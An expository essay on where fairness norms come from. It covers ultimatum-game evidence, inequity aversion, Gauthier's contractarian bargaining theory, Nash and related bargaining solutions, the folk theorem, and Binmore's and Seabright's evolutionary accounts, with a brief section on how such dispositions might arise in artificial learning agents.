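# Where Fairness Norms Come From: Self-Interested Bargaining, Inborn Dispositions and Artificial Agents That Learn to Cooperate

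## What does it mean to ask where fairness norms come from?

A fairness norm is a shared rule about how people should divide the gains and burdens of cooperation, such as "equal shares for equal work", and people resent or punish those who break it. Philosophers argued about the source of these rules long before anyone ran experiments on them. Economists, biologists and psychologists have joined the debate since the early 1980s, and much of the disputed evidence comes from one simple game.

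### The ultimatum game

Two strangers have 10 euros to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers a split. The other, the responder, can accept it or reject it, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. They play only once and cannot negotiate. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money and expects this should offer the smallest possible amount above zero.

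People do not play it like that. After a workshop in 1977, the economist Werner Güth received 1,000 German marks for experiments, which he used to find out what players would do (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), players divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer in 21 games between first-time players was 37 per cent of the sum, and seven proposers offered exactly half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

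Offers in later experiments were mostly higher. Güth and Kocher report that the average is around 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from several countries and found that 71 per cent were offers of 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, while only about 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Averages differ between societies. Small stakes do not explain the pattern. When Indonesian players divided 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for them, 57 per cent of the offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum.

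Proposers' behaviour is easier to explain than responders'. Because responders often reject low offers, a proposer earns most by offering about 40 per cent or an equal split, so even a selfish proposer with good information would look generous. But a responder who rejects 2 euros out of 10 gives up 2 euros to make sure that a stranger loses 8. As Güth and Kocher point out, a preference for efficiency cannot explain this either. A rejection destroys the whole sum, whereas people who give up money for the group in other experiments at least make the total larger.

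Where do the refusal and the rule of near-equal shares it enforces come from? One answer, in its simplest form, is that fair terms are those that self-interested parties settle on, because each needs the others' cooperation and must give something in return. The rival answer is that people are born with a fairness disposition, a tendency to prefer, expect or enforce fair divisions even when doing so leaves them worse off. On this view, the norm is only a statement of what people already feel.

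Behaviour in the ultimatum game does not by itself show whether fairness norms are inborn or learned through self-interested bargaining. Players who reject low offers give up money, which seems to favour the inborn answer. But a person who has learned over years of repeated dealings never to accept bad terms may do the same in the laboratory out of habit, even though it no longer benefits them.

### Origin, mechanism and justification

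Suppose that landowners and tenants in a valley split every harvest evenly, and that everyone there considers this fair. Someone who asks where the norm comes from might be asking about its origin, meaning how it became the rule in the valley. Perhaps tenants moved away whenever owners took more than half, and owners replaced tenants who demanded more than half. The question might instead be about mechanism, meaning what leads a tenant to hand over half today, such as habit, fear of eviction or a conviction that half is right. Or it might be about justification, meaning whether half is a just share at all, given that the tenant does the ploughing.

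People often confuse these questions, but answering one does not settle the others. For example, explaining where a norm came from does not necessarily justify it. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, so a contract that people really did make long ago could explain a rule without giving anyone today a reason to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractarianism* also describes theorists who read the social contract as a historical agreement among some people to dominate others, by race or by sex. If they are right about the history, the agreement explains the resulting rules but does not justify them, because its terms were unjust.

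Biologists use the terms "ultimate" and "proximate" to distinguish origin from mechanism. An ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation concerns how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The distinction goes back to the biologist Ernst Mayr, whose example of bird migration Vromen (2017) retells in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*. The ultimate explanation for why the birds fly south is that their ancestors who migrated left more offspring than birds that stayed. The proximate explanation is that shorter days and a drop in temperature set off a mechanism inside the bird. A biologist can accept both explanations.

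An ultimate explanation of why a behaviour evolved does not settle which psychological mechanism produces it. This matters for fairness because many people infer the mechanism from the evolutionary explanation. Reciprocal altruism, for example, is the theory that natural selection favours helping others, even at a disadvantage to oneself, when they are likely to return the help. Vromen notes that Robert Trivers, who proposed the theory, thought gratitude, generosity and moral anger could produce the same pattern of behaviour as shrewd calculation, so people who help one another need not be calculating the return.

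The word "why" adds to the confusion because people use it to ask for either kind of explanation. De Quervain and colleagues asked why people punish those who break norms when they gain nothing material from it, and proposed that punishers get satisfaction from punishing. Critics read this as a failed evolutionary explanation, but Vromen finds that the researchers were using brain scans to look for the motive and had left the evolution of the trait to other models. Even when a motive explains an act, how the motive evolved can still need explaining.

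The claims that fairness norms are bargained and that they are inborn can therefore both be true if they answer different questions. People may be born with a dislike of unfair terms, and natural selection may have favoured that dislike because of how bargaining went among their ancestors. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) defend a view of this kind in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, arguing that humans evolved in competition to be chosen as partners, where those who offered too little found no partners and those who offered too much were exploited. In *The Origins of Fairness*, Baumard so presents his theory as both naturalistic and contractualist.

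This does not resolve every disagreement, though. The claim that responders work out in the moment what they could get elsewhere conflicts with the claim that they react from an inborn aversion, because both are about mechanism. Similarly, people disagree about whether genes carry the rule of equal shares or each generation learns it from the last, which are both claims about origin. There are also intermediate positions, such as that people might inherit a readiness to pick up whatever norm is current, while bargaining supplies its content. Culture can also influence genes. Vromen describes the argument that, where norm-breakers lose access to shared food and to mates, selection favours people who internalise norms.

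### A formula for the disposition

What would it mean, exactly, to dislike unfair terms? Fehr and Schmidt gave the standard formal answer, inequity aversion: a preference that counts a difference between one's own payoff and another's as a loss. For two players, where x is a player's own payoff and y is the other's, the player's utility is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The weight *a* measures how much the player minds being behind, and *b* how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least zero and less than one. They also assume that *b* is no larger than *a*, so the player minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. With both weights at zero, the formula describes a purely selfish player.

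Now let the players divide a sum of 1, and let the responder face an offer x of less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − x, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2x. Accepting gives a utility of x − a(1 − 2x). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, hence with no inequality, and gives zero. The responder accepts if

x − a(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, that is, x(1 + 2a) ≥ a

and the smallest acceptable share is x = a/(1 + 2a). At that exact point the responder is indifferent. With a = 1 the threshold is one third: out of 10 euros, an offer of 3 has a utility of 3 − 4 = −1 and fails, while an offer of 4 has a utility of 4 − 2 = 2 and succeeds. With a = 1/3 the threshold is one fifth, so anybody who rejects a fifth must have a weight above 1/3. However large a becomes, the threshold never reaches one half.

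The same formula shows that a generous offer need not come from concern for the other player. A proposer with b below one half would rather keep each extra euro than hand it over, but if he knows that the responder has a = 1, he offers a third to avoid rejection. To separate fear of rejection from concern for the other player, experimenters use the dictator game, in which one player divides the sum and the other has no say. The formula predicts that a dictator with b below one half gives nothing and one with b above it gives half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some dictators' choices do not fit this straight-line version.

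Selfish-looking behaviour doesn't prove selfish motives either. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make an offer to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt explain this without assuming that these players were any less averse to inequality. A single proposer cannot prevent an unequal outcome by offering less, because another will outbid him, so he may as well try to win.

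The formula describes how strongly somebody minds a departure from a fairness norm, but it takes the norm itself as given. Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs as the standard of fairness because laboratory players arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. The standard changes when those conditions do. Güth and Kocher report that when experimenters auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, offers clustered around a third of the sum.

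### What "inborn" can mean for an artificial agent

A reward-maximising learner is an artificial agent that learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Its designer supplies the reward, a number the agent receives after it acts, and a procedure that makes actions more frequent when they lead to higher totals. If such an agent plays the responder with money as its reward, it may begin by accepting and rejecting at random. Rejection always brings zero and acceptance brings something, so in a one-off game it gradually learns to accept. Artificial agents are not born, so I call their concern for fairness "inborn" if it is present in their reward, design or initial training. A designer could, for instance, subtract Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties from the money. The concern is "bargained" if the agent acquires it through interaction with others. Language models are hard to classify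 this way because their initial training comes before they interact with anyone, but uses human text that contains a long record of other people's interactions.

### Contracts, and what happens without one

The bargaining answer has a long history in philosophy, where it has two versions that are easy to confuse. Contractarianism, which descends from Thomas Hobbes, holds that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would agree to, given what each could get without agreement. David Gauthier is its best-known modern defender. Contractualism, which descends from Immanuel Kant, starts from respect for persons. It holds that moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject, in T. M. Scanlon's version, or that everyone would accept under impartial conditions. John Rawls imagined such conditions as a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their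 own place in society. Some psychologists use one word for both traditions, as Le Pargneux (2025) does in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, though he still distinguishes them.

The difference shows up in the disagreement payoff, which is what each party receives if they don't agree. In the ultimatum game it is zero for both players. Suppose instead that two people can produce 100 together, but working alone one would make 60 and the other nothing. No self-interested bargain can leave the stronger party with less than 60, so only the remaining 40 is open to negotiation. A contractualist can ask why that 60 should count at all. Rawls objected that unconstrained bargaining gives "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that contractarians face an awkward choice, because moral limits on the starting point assume part of what the agreement was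 supposed to produce, but without any limits the outcome may not look moral.

Even with equal starting points, self-interest may not pick out a fair division. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a total at the same time. They receive their claims if these fit within the total, and nothing otherwise. If the total is 100 and both claim 50, neither can gain by changing only their own claim, since a player who claims more gets nothing and one who claims less gets less. Game theorists call such a pair of claims a Nash equilibrium. But claims of 90 and 10 are also a Nash equilibrium, and so are 99 and 1, because the player who claims 1 would get nothing by claiming 2.

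Güth and Kocher observe that the ultimatum game also has multiple equilibria. If a responder's strategy is to reject everything below 70, the proposer's best reply is to offer 70. Theorists usually discard that equilibrium because the threat is not credible, since a self-interested responder who was actually offered 69 would take it. This argument doesn't apply to the demand game, where neither player sees the other's claim before choosing. A contractarian who wants to derive equal shares from self-interest therefore needs another reason for rational parties to settle on 50 and 50 over 90 and 10. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for picking one division, which they call bargaining solutions.

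## Would rational, self-interested bargainers agree to fair terms?

Thomas Hobbes gave an early and famous version of the bargaining answer in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no government would live in a war of all against all, so each would gain by giving up some liberty to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. This explains why selfish people would want an agreement, but not how they would share the benefits. Philosophers had no precise way to work out the shares until the mathematician John Nash published his analysis of bargaining in 1950. Richard Braithwaite applied it to a problem of fair division in a 1954 lecture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), and David Gauthier later built a moral theory on bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

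In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Gauthier asked what use a theory of morals could be unless each individual's own reason endorsed the duties it recommends. To meet that standard, he could not appeal to sympathy or a sense of justice, because a person who had neither would be unmoved. If his argument works, fairness norms do not depend on people being disposed to be fair.

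### Gauthier's argument

In the earlier example, two people can produce 100 together, while alone one would make 60 and the other nothing. Cooperation therefore adds 40, which Gauthier calls the cooperative surplus. Both people have a reason to make a deal as long as each gets some of this surplus.

To divide the surplus, each party first claims as much of it as he could take without leaving the other worse off than no deal would. Here each claims all 40, so someone has to give way. Gauthier measures how far a person gives way as a fraction of the claim:

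relative concession = (gain claimed − gain accepted) / gain claimed

If they split the surplus 30 to 10, one concedes a quarter of his claim and the other three quarters. At 20 each, both concede half, and any other split makes one of them concede more. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome where the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Here that is the equal split, which leaves the stronger party with 80 and the weaker with 20. Gauthier thought selfish people would accept the rule because whoever faces the largest concession has the strongest reason to hold out, and no one can expect another rational person to give up more than he would himself. Braybrooke (1982), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, describes the same rule as giving everyone the largest equal relative advantage.

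The bargainers also have to keep their agreement. Once one party has done his share, the other may gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that a rational person would become a constrained maximiser, someone who keeps fair bargains with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he would gain by breaking one.

In the last step, Gauthier lets the stronger party count the 60 if he makes it by farming his own land, but not if he makes it by robbing the other. Gauthier excludes robbery with a rule about starting positions, the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke.

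### Four rules for dividing the gains

Gauthier's rule and its rivals can give different answers for the same two people. The economist Ken Binmore compares bargaining solutions using a small example, which Ślepowroński reproduces in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*. Adam and Eve want to meet and have ten places to choose from, which they like to different degrees. If they never meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2 in Binmore's version, but here both get zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

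| Location | Adam | Eve | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Smaller fraction of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 216 | 6 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 544 | 16 | 34.8% |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 608 | 19 | 41.3% |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 52 | 660 | 22 | 47.8% |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 728 | 26 | 60.9% |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 748 | 22 | 61.1% |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 720 | 18 | 50.0% |
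| 9 | 44 | 8 | 52 | 352 | 8 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Let x and y be the payoffs of Adam and Eve, and let x₀ and y₀ be their disagreement payoffs. The utilitarian solution maximises the total:

x + y

This is largest at location 8, where Adam gets 40 and Eve 18. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains:

min(x − x₀, y − y₀)

It picks location 6, with payoffs of (28, 26). When the parties can divide things finely, this rule makes their gains equal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains:

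(x − x₀)(y − y₀)

It picks location 7, with payoffs of (34, 22). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares each gain with the best that the person could have got without pushing the other below the disagreement payoff. If X and Y are those best payoffs, it maximises

min[(x − x₀)/(X − x₀), (y − y₀)/(Y − y₀)]

Adam's best is 46 and Eve's is 36. At location 7 Eve gets 61.1 per cent of her best, and at location 6 Adam gets 60.9 per cent of his, so the rule narrowly picks location 7. For two people this rule is the same as Gauthier's. Eve makes the larger relative concession at location 7, 38.9 per cent, and at any other location one of them would have to concede more.

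Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of the parties' gains from four conditions on a rational agreement. Neither party could do better without the other doing worse (efficiency). If their situations are identical, they get the same (symmetry). The units used to measure each party's utility don't affect the outcome (scale invariance). If the parties would choose an outcome from a list, they would still choose it after other options were removed (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

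The table shows how these conditions lead to the outcome with the largest product. Scale invariance allows us to double Adam's numbers and triple Eve's. The new payoffs add up to 134 at locations 3 to 8 and to less elsewhere. If Adam and Eve could divide 134 however they liked, their positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would give them 67 each. They can reach that division by meeting at location 7 eleven times out of twelve and at location 6 the other time. They can't reach some other divisions of 134, but those are irrelevant alternatives, so ruling them out doesn't change the solution. In the original units, 67 each is 33.5 for Adam and about 22.3 for Eve, which is also where the product is largest if they can alternate between places. The single place closest to this outcome is location 7.

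Gauthier rejected the last of Nash's conditions. To see what might be wrong with it, suppose two people can have 75 each, or 100 for either one and nothing for the other, or any lottery over these. Nash's solution gives them 75 each. Now add an option worth 100 to the first person and 70 to the second. With lotteries between this option and her favourite outcome, the second person can get more than before whenever the first person gets more than zero. Yet Nash's solution now gives him 100 and her 70, which is 5 less than she had before. With the added option, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 77. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory lists several such conditions and concludes that no solution is clearly best, since each meets some plausible conditions and violates others.

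The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also require a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which selfish bargainers have no obvious reason to supply. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010) works through Binmore's example with one unit of Eve's utility counting as much as two of Adam's. At this rate, the utilitarian solution moves from location 8 to location 3, and Adam's utility drops from 40 to 16. The egalitarian solution moves the other way, to a mixture of locations 7 and 8, because Adam now needs more units to match Eve's gain. The Nash solution doesn't change. Setting the exchange rate is arguably already a moral judgment, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions suit a contractarian better.

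They still only describe outcomes. A model of alternating offers, which Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein developed, describes how selfish people might get there. Two players take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay shrinks the value of the sum to a fraction δ of what it was. A proposer has to offer just enough that the other would not rather wait a round and propose instead. If a proposer's share is s, the other must get δs, so

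s + δs = 1, and s = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 53 per cent, and the shares approach one half as the loss from delay shrinks. This result supports the contractarian, because nobody in the model cares about fairness and the division of 90 to 10 is no longer stable. But the model gives a unique answer only for two players and a perfectly divisible good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explains. The more patient player also gets a larger share. If a round of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent for one player and by 20 per cent for the other, perhaps because he is hungry or in debt, the patient player gets about 71 per cent when he proposes first.

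### When one party needs the deal less

Bargaining theory therefore gives equal shares to people in the same position. If utility rises in step with money, two people with equal prospects and 100 to divide get 50 each under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. The utilitarian solution doesn't pick out one division, since every way of dividing the full 100 has the same total utility. Fairness norms also have to cover people who are in different positions, and the account has trouble with those cases.

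Suppose Adam finds a pleasant way to spend the day alone, which raises his disagreement payoff from 0 to 20. Eve still gets nothing if they don't meet, and the ten places are worth exactly what they were before. The gains at the places that matter are now:

| Location | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 26 | 208 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 22 | 308 | 14 |
| 8 | 20 | 18 | 360 | 18 |
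| 9 | 24 | 8 | 192 | 8 |

The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all move to location 8, with payoffs of (40, 18). The utilitarian solution was already there, and it ignores disagreement payoffs. Under the egalitarian rule, Eve's payoff has fallen from 26 to 18 because of something that happened to Adam. "Egalitarian" here means equal gains over what each party started with, which is far from what most people mean by equality.

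Self-interest rules out locations 1 to 4, where Adam would get less than 20, but it does not require location 8, because he would still gain by accepting 28 at location 6. According to *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, John Rawls had two central objections to Nash bargaining as a model of the social contract: threat advantage influences the outcome, and there are many competing solutions. Both objections apply to Adam and Eve. The only justification for giving Adam 40 is that he could do without Eve more easily than she could do without him, which Rawls did not accept as a basis for justice.

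Braithwaite's own example is more extreme. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, live in neighbouring flats with a thin wall between them and have to divide up the evenings for playing. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once. Matthew minds the din slightly less than silence, so he can threaten to play regardless. Nash's solution gives Luke one evening in fourteen and Matthew the other thirteen. Matthew's threat advantage, to which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this imbalance, explains only part of it. If Matthew minded the din as much as silence, the same formula would still give Luke only one evening in seven. Luke also loses out because he rather enjoys listening to Matthew, whereas Matthew gets little from the piano, so a bargaining solution can also penalise people for being easy to please.

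### The proviso and the charge of circularity

Gauthier agreed that some threats should not count, and he used the proviso to exclude them. As Lehning (1990) describes it in *Right Constraints?*, the proviso forbids people to make others worse off except where they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. You make someone worse off if she fares worse than she could expect to in your absence. Pushing someone into a river therefore makes her worse off, but failing to pull her out does not, because she would have drowned without you anyway.

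The proviso can change a bargain considerably. Suppose Adam gets his 20 by taking Eve's food, which is also worth 20 to her. If the theft counts as part of the starting point, the disagreement payoffs are (20, 0), and Nash's solution gives Adam 40 and Eve 18. The proviso rules out the theft because Eve would have kept her food in Adam's absence. The disagreement payoffs become (0, 20), and Nash's solution moves to location 4, where Adam gets 19 and Eve 32. But if Adam's 20 comes only from his own pleasant day, the proviso allows it and he still gets 40. Gauthier can therefore answer the complaint about coercion. His proviso doesn't answer the objection that luck, talent or inherited land are also poor reasons for a larger share, and he didn't intend it to.

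Critics say that a selfish Adam would not accept the proviso, since it leaves him 21 units worse off, and that Gauthier has put into the starting point the fairness he meant to derive from the bargain. The charge seems to me largely right. Gauthier replies with an example of masters who free their slaves, to save the cost of guards and whips, on condition that the slaves go on serving them. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep that promise. An agreement that builds on coercion lasts only as long as the coercion does, so people who want willing cooperation have a selfish reason to start from a position free of coercion.

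This works when the victims can later refuse. If the masters can easily bring back the whips, the former slaves will serve out of fear, and the masters lose nothing by bargaining from that threat. The proviso is therefore most convincing between people whose power is already roughly balanced, who need it least. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* relies on morality more openly. It has bargainers choose their disagreement payoffs as rights, under a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian concern for others. That may be a good theory of justice, but it does not derive fairness from self-interest.

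### Keeping the bargain

Fair terms are of little use if people break them. Hobbes raised this problem through a character he called the Foole, who asks why he should keep his side of an agreement after the other party has performed. Suppose two people who have made a deal get 2 each if both keep it and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

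Gauthier has people choose what kind of person to be before they choose how to act. A constrained maximiser keeps deals with others who will keep them, so two constrained maximisers get 2 each. When a constrained maximiser meets someone who always cheats if it pays, he recognises this and doesn't keep the deal either, so both get 1. If everyone can tell what kind of person everyone else is, being a constrained maximiser never does worse and sometimes does better.

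People are not that easy to read, as Gauthier knew. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that a cheat fools one of them, and r the fraction of constrained maximisers in the population. A constrained maximiser can expect r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q), and a cheat r(1 + 2q) + (1 − r). Constraint pays if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

When half the population is constrained, constrained people must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. When only a tenth is constrained, they must do so more than eleven times as often. So the argument may give people a reason to keep cooperating in a society where many already do, but it gives the first few cooperators very little reason to start.

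A harder problem is that a person gains from having the disposition, or seeming to have it, but loses by acting on it. Once the other party has kept their side of the bargain, a selfish person still gains by cheating. Binmore (2007), whose *The Origins of Fair Play* gives his own evolutionary account of fairness, dismisses attempts to get round this problem. He argues that rational players don't cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the conditions for rational cooperation.

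Hobbes answered the Foole by appealing to reputation, since people will not make future agreements with someone known to break them. Suppose everyone cooperates with those in good standing and refuses to cooperate with known cheats. A cheat gets 3 once and then 1 in every later encounter, while an honest person gets 2 every time. An honest person does at least as well as a cheat if the chance of a further encounter is at least one half each time. This argument needs no new theory of rationality, but it does require people to know who has cheated, which becomes harder as communities grow. The same threat can also enforce unfair terms. If Adam and Eve meet every week, the fear of losing future meetings can hold Eve to location 9, where she gets 8, just as it can hold Adam to location 6. The general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem, explains how selfish people can keep an agreement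 but not which agreement they will keep.

Gauthier tried to limit the choice with narrow compliance, a disposition to keep only bargains that are close to fair. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) amends the definition to repair a flaw that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in it. But the disposition is still hard to justify on selfish grounds. Someone who turns down 8 when the alternative is nothing behaves like the responder who rejects 2 euros out of 10. A reputation for such refusals is useful if it leads others to make better offers, but if they insist just as stubbornly on unfair terms, the self-interested choice is to give in.

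Gauthier later gave up part of the theory. Hurley, reviewing the essays collected in *Rational Deliberation* (2022), describes how Gauthier came to reject the idea that an individual act is rational only if it maximises the agent's own payoff. He argued instead that rational people act so that together they leave no mutual benefit unused, which makes keeping the deal the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma. He still used his old rule for dividing the gains, now called maximin proportional gain, but argued more generally that any acceptable account of mutual advantage must be relatively efficient and relatively fair. Fairness thus became a condition on the agreement, whereas the original project had tried to derive it from the bargaining. He also compared morality to friendship. A person who helps his friends only when it benefits him is not a true friend, and on Gauthier's later view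 a person who keeps promises only for the benefit is not a true cooperator. A true cooperator treats the promise itself as a reason, which a purely self-interested bargainer does not do.

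## Can fair division become a convention without a sense of fairness?

Gauthier's true cooperator keeps a promise because it is a promise. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought that justice could not rest on promises, because promising is itself a practice that needs explaining. A promise means nothing among people who have not yet learned to rely on each other's word. He also denied that justice is an instinct, because our natural affections favour family and friends, whereas justice may require us to return a fortune to a miser whom nobody likes.

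Hume's answer was that justice is a convention. Two men rowing a boat pull in time without having promised to, because each does better by keeping the stroke as long as the other does. In the same way, I leave your goods alone as long as you leave mine alone. Such a rule develops slowly and gains force as people see others keeping it. Hume did not think this took much goodwill. In a passage Binmore quotes, he wrote, "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness".

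In modern terms, Hume's rowers are at a Nash equilibrium. Rowing is an easy case, though, because both men want the same thing. Two people dividing a harvest both want to avoid a quarrel, but each wants a larger share.

### Too many stable arrangements

The folk theorem shows how large this problem is. Several game theorists found it independently in the early 1950s, and it applies to people who expect to keep dealing with each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two players, Ann and Ben, get 2 each if both keep the deal and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. The worst Ben can do to Ann over time is to cheat at every meeting. Her best reply is to cheat too, which gives her 1. This is her minimax payoff, the most she can secure when the other player is trying to keep her payoff as low as possible.

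According to the theorem, if players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can see each other's moves, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff on average. Nobody gains by departing from the pattern, because anyone who does gets the minimax payoff from then on.

Keeping every deal is one such pattern. Suppose instead that Ann cheats at every third meeting and Ben never does. Ann averages 2.33 and Ben 1.33. Ben still prefers this to 1, so he accepts it. The arrangement is also efficient, since no other would give Ben more without giving Ann less. So even the efficient equilibria are numerous, and many are unequal.

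### Binmore's theory

Ken Binmore's central claim is that fairness norms evolved to choose among these equilibria. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) gives the example of guests at a polite dinner sharing a dish that is too small. They usually divide it without discussion, and each knows roughly what the others will accept as a fair share. A group could also let a leader decide, but Binmore argues that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and so needed another method. In his view, any solution was better than none, much as the side of the road people drive on matters less than that they all pick the same one.

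Binmore thinks the rule they hit on resembles Rawls's original position, in which people choose from behind a veil of ignorance. To explain why evolution would produce anything so elaborate, he starts with food sharing. A vampire bat that fails to feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones who have helped them before. Two early foragers with a similar mutual insurance arrangement would not know in advance which of them would come home with food. Each would have an interest in terms that were bearable in either position, so they would already be choosing behind a real veil of uncertainty.

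The original position also requires Ann to imagine being Ben, not just an unlucky Ann. Binmore suggests that this ability came from family life, because natural selection leads animals to give weight to their relatives' welfare. By the usual calculation, a full cousin's welfare counts one eighth as much as one's own. People could then have extended the habit to strangers by treating them as honorary kin.

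Suppose one rule gives Ann 90 and Ben 20, and another gives them 50 each. Someone behind the veil, with an even chance of turning out to be Ann or Ben, values the first rule at 55 and the second at 50, so she picks the first. The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Binmore agrees with him if some outside power enforces the choice.

Early foragers had no such power. Whoever turns out to be Ben has 20, and would rather go back behind the veil, where his prospects were worth 55. He never actually agreed to the division, and nobody can hold him to it. With equal shares, neither person would gain from drawing places again. Binmore therefore expects an egalitarian result wherever no outside power can enforce the agreement. Rawls reached a similar result, but he gave priority to the worst-off, which required him to depart from standard decision theory, and he assumed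 that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore keeps standard decision theory and does not assume this duty.

"Egalitarian" needs a qualification here. Binmore's rule equalises gains after dividing each by a number that he calls a social index:

Ann's gain / Ann's index = Ben's gain / Ben's index

If Ann's index is twice Ben's, a fair division of a surplus of 30 gives her 20 and him 10. Binmore points out that psychologists studying what people consider equitable had found the same proportional rule, which goes back to Aristotle. The psychologists could not predict what would count as a person's worth in a given setting.

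Binmore's distinction between what genes and culture contribute follows from this formula. He believes that the procedure is inborn and universal, while each society settles its own indices, just as people inherit a capacity for language but learn French or Japanese. So he considers fair division only partly a convention. He argues that in a stable setting, social evolution adjusts the indices until the fair division matches the Nash solution, which is what the parties would have got by bargaining with whatever power they had.

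This concedes a lot to power, as Binmore openly admits. He says that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, never as a substitute for it. The fairness norm therefore has an independent effect mainly after circumstances change, while people are still using the old indices. Anyone who shares Rawls's objection to threat advantage will have the same objection here, because threats still affect the division through the indices.

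As evidence for the inborn part, Binmore cites hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, from the Kalahari to Greenland. Anthropologists report that these societies tolerated no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Binmore acknowledges that people hoarded food when they could get away with it, and that some shared only to escape their neighbours' envy. But he also says that a society's rules depend closely on how it makes its living, which weakens the case that the sharing rules are inborn. Foragers everywhere have to deal with meat that spoils and hunters who often come home with nothing, so they could have learned similar rules in response to these problems.

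In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that people use anything as complicated as the original position. Binmore had listed giving way in traffic among the everyday problems that fairness solves. Sugden replied that at a crossroads he gives way to whoever arrived first because he has learned that other drivers do the same, and that he doesn't simulate a bargain with the other driver behind a veil of ignorance. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places, and drivers who break it seem unfair simply because everyone else relies on it. Binmore answered that Sugden treats fairness norms like any other convention, whereas Binmore thinks Harsanyi and Rawls found something real about how these norms work. For traffic, at least, Sugden's explanation needs fewer assumptions and fits what drivers do.

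### Would selfish foragers have needed fairness?

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that Binmore faces a dilemma. Binmore assumes that people care about themselves and their relatives, and that only the fear of punishment makes them cooperate with anybody else. For this to work, foragers must have watched each other closely. But people who watch each other that closely can bargain over who gets what. Somebody who instead consulted a veil of ignorance would do worse than a neighbour who pressed his own interests, so it is hard to see why a gene for consulting it would spread. If foragers did not watch each other closely, one who found honey could eat some, hide the rest and tell nobody, and much of the cooperation that Binmore wants to explain would collapse.

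Seabright's proposed solution is that some people return kindness for kindness and take revenge on cheats even when they don't benefit from it. A small number may be enough, because selfish people can then gain by behaving well and being taken for one of them. Seabright adds that people who reciprocate would need a way to show what they are like, and suggests that laughter, which is very hard to fake, may have been one.

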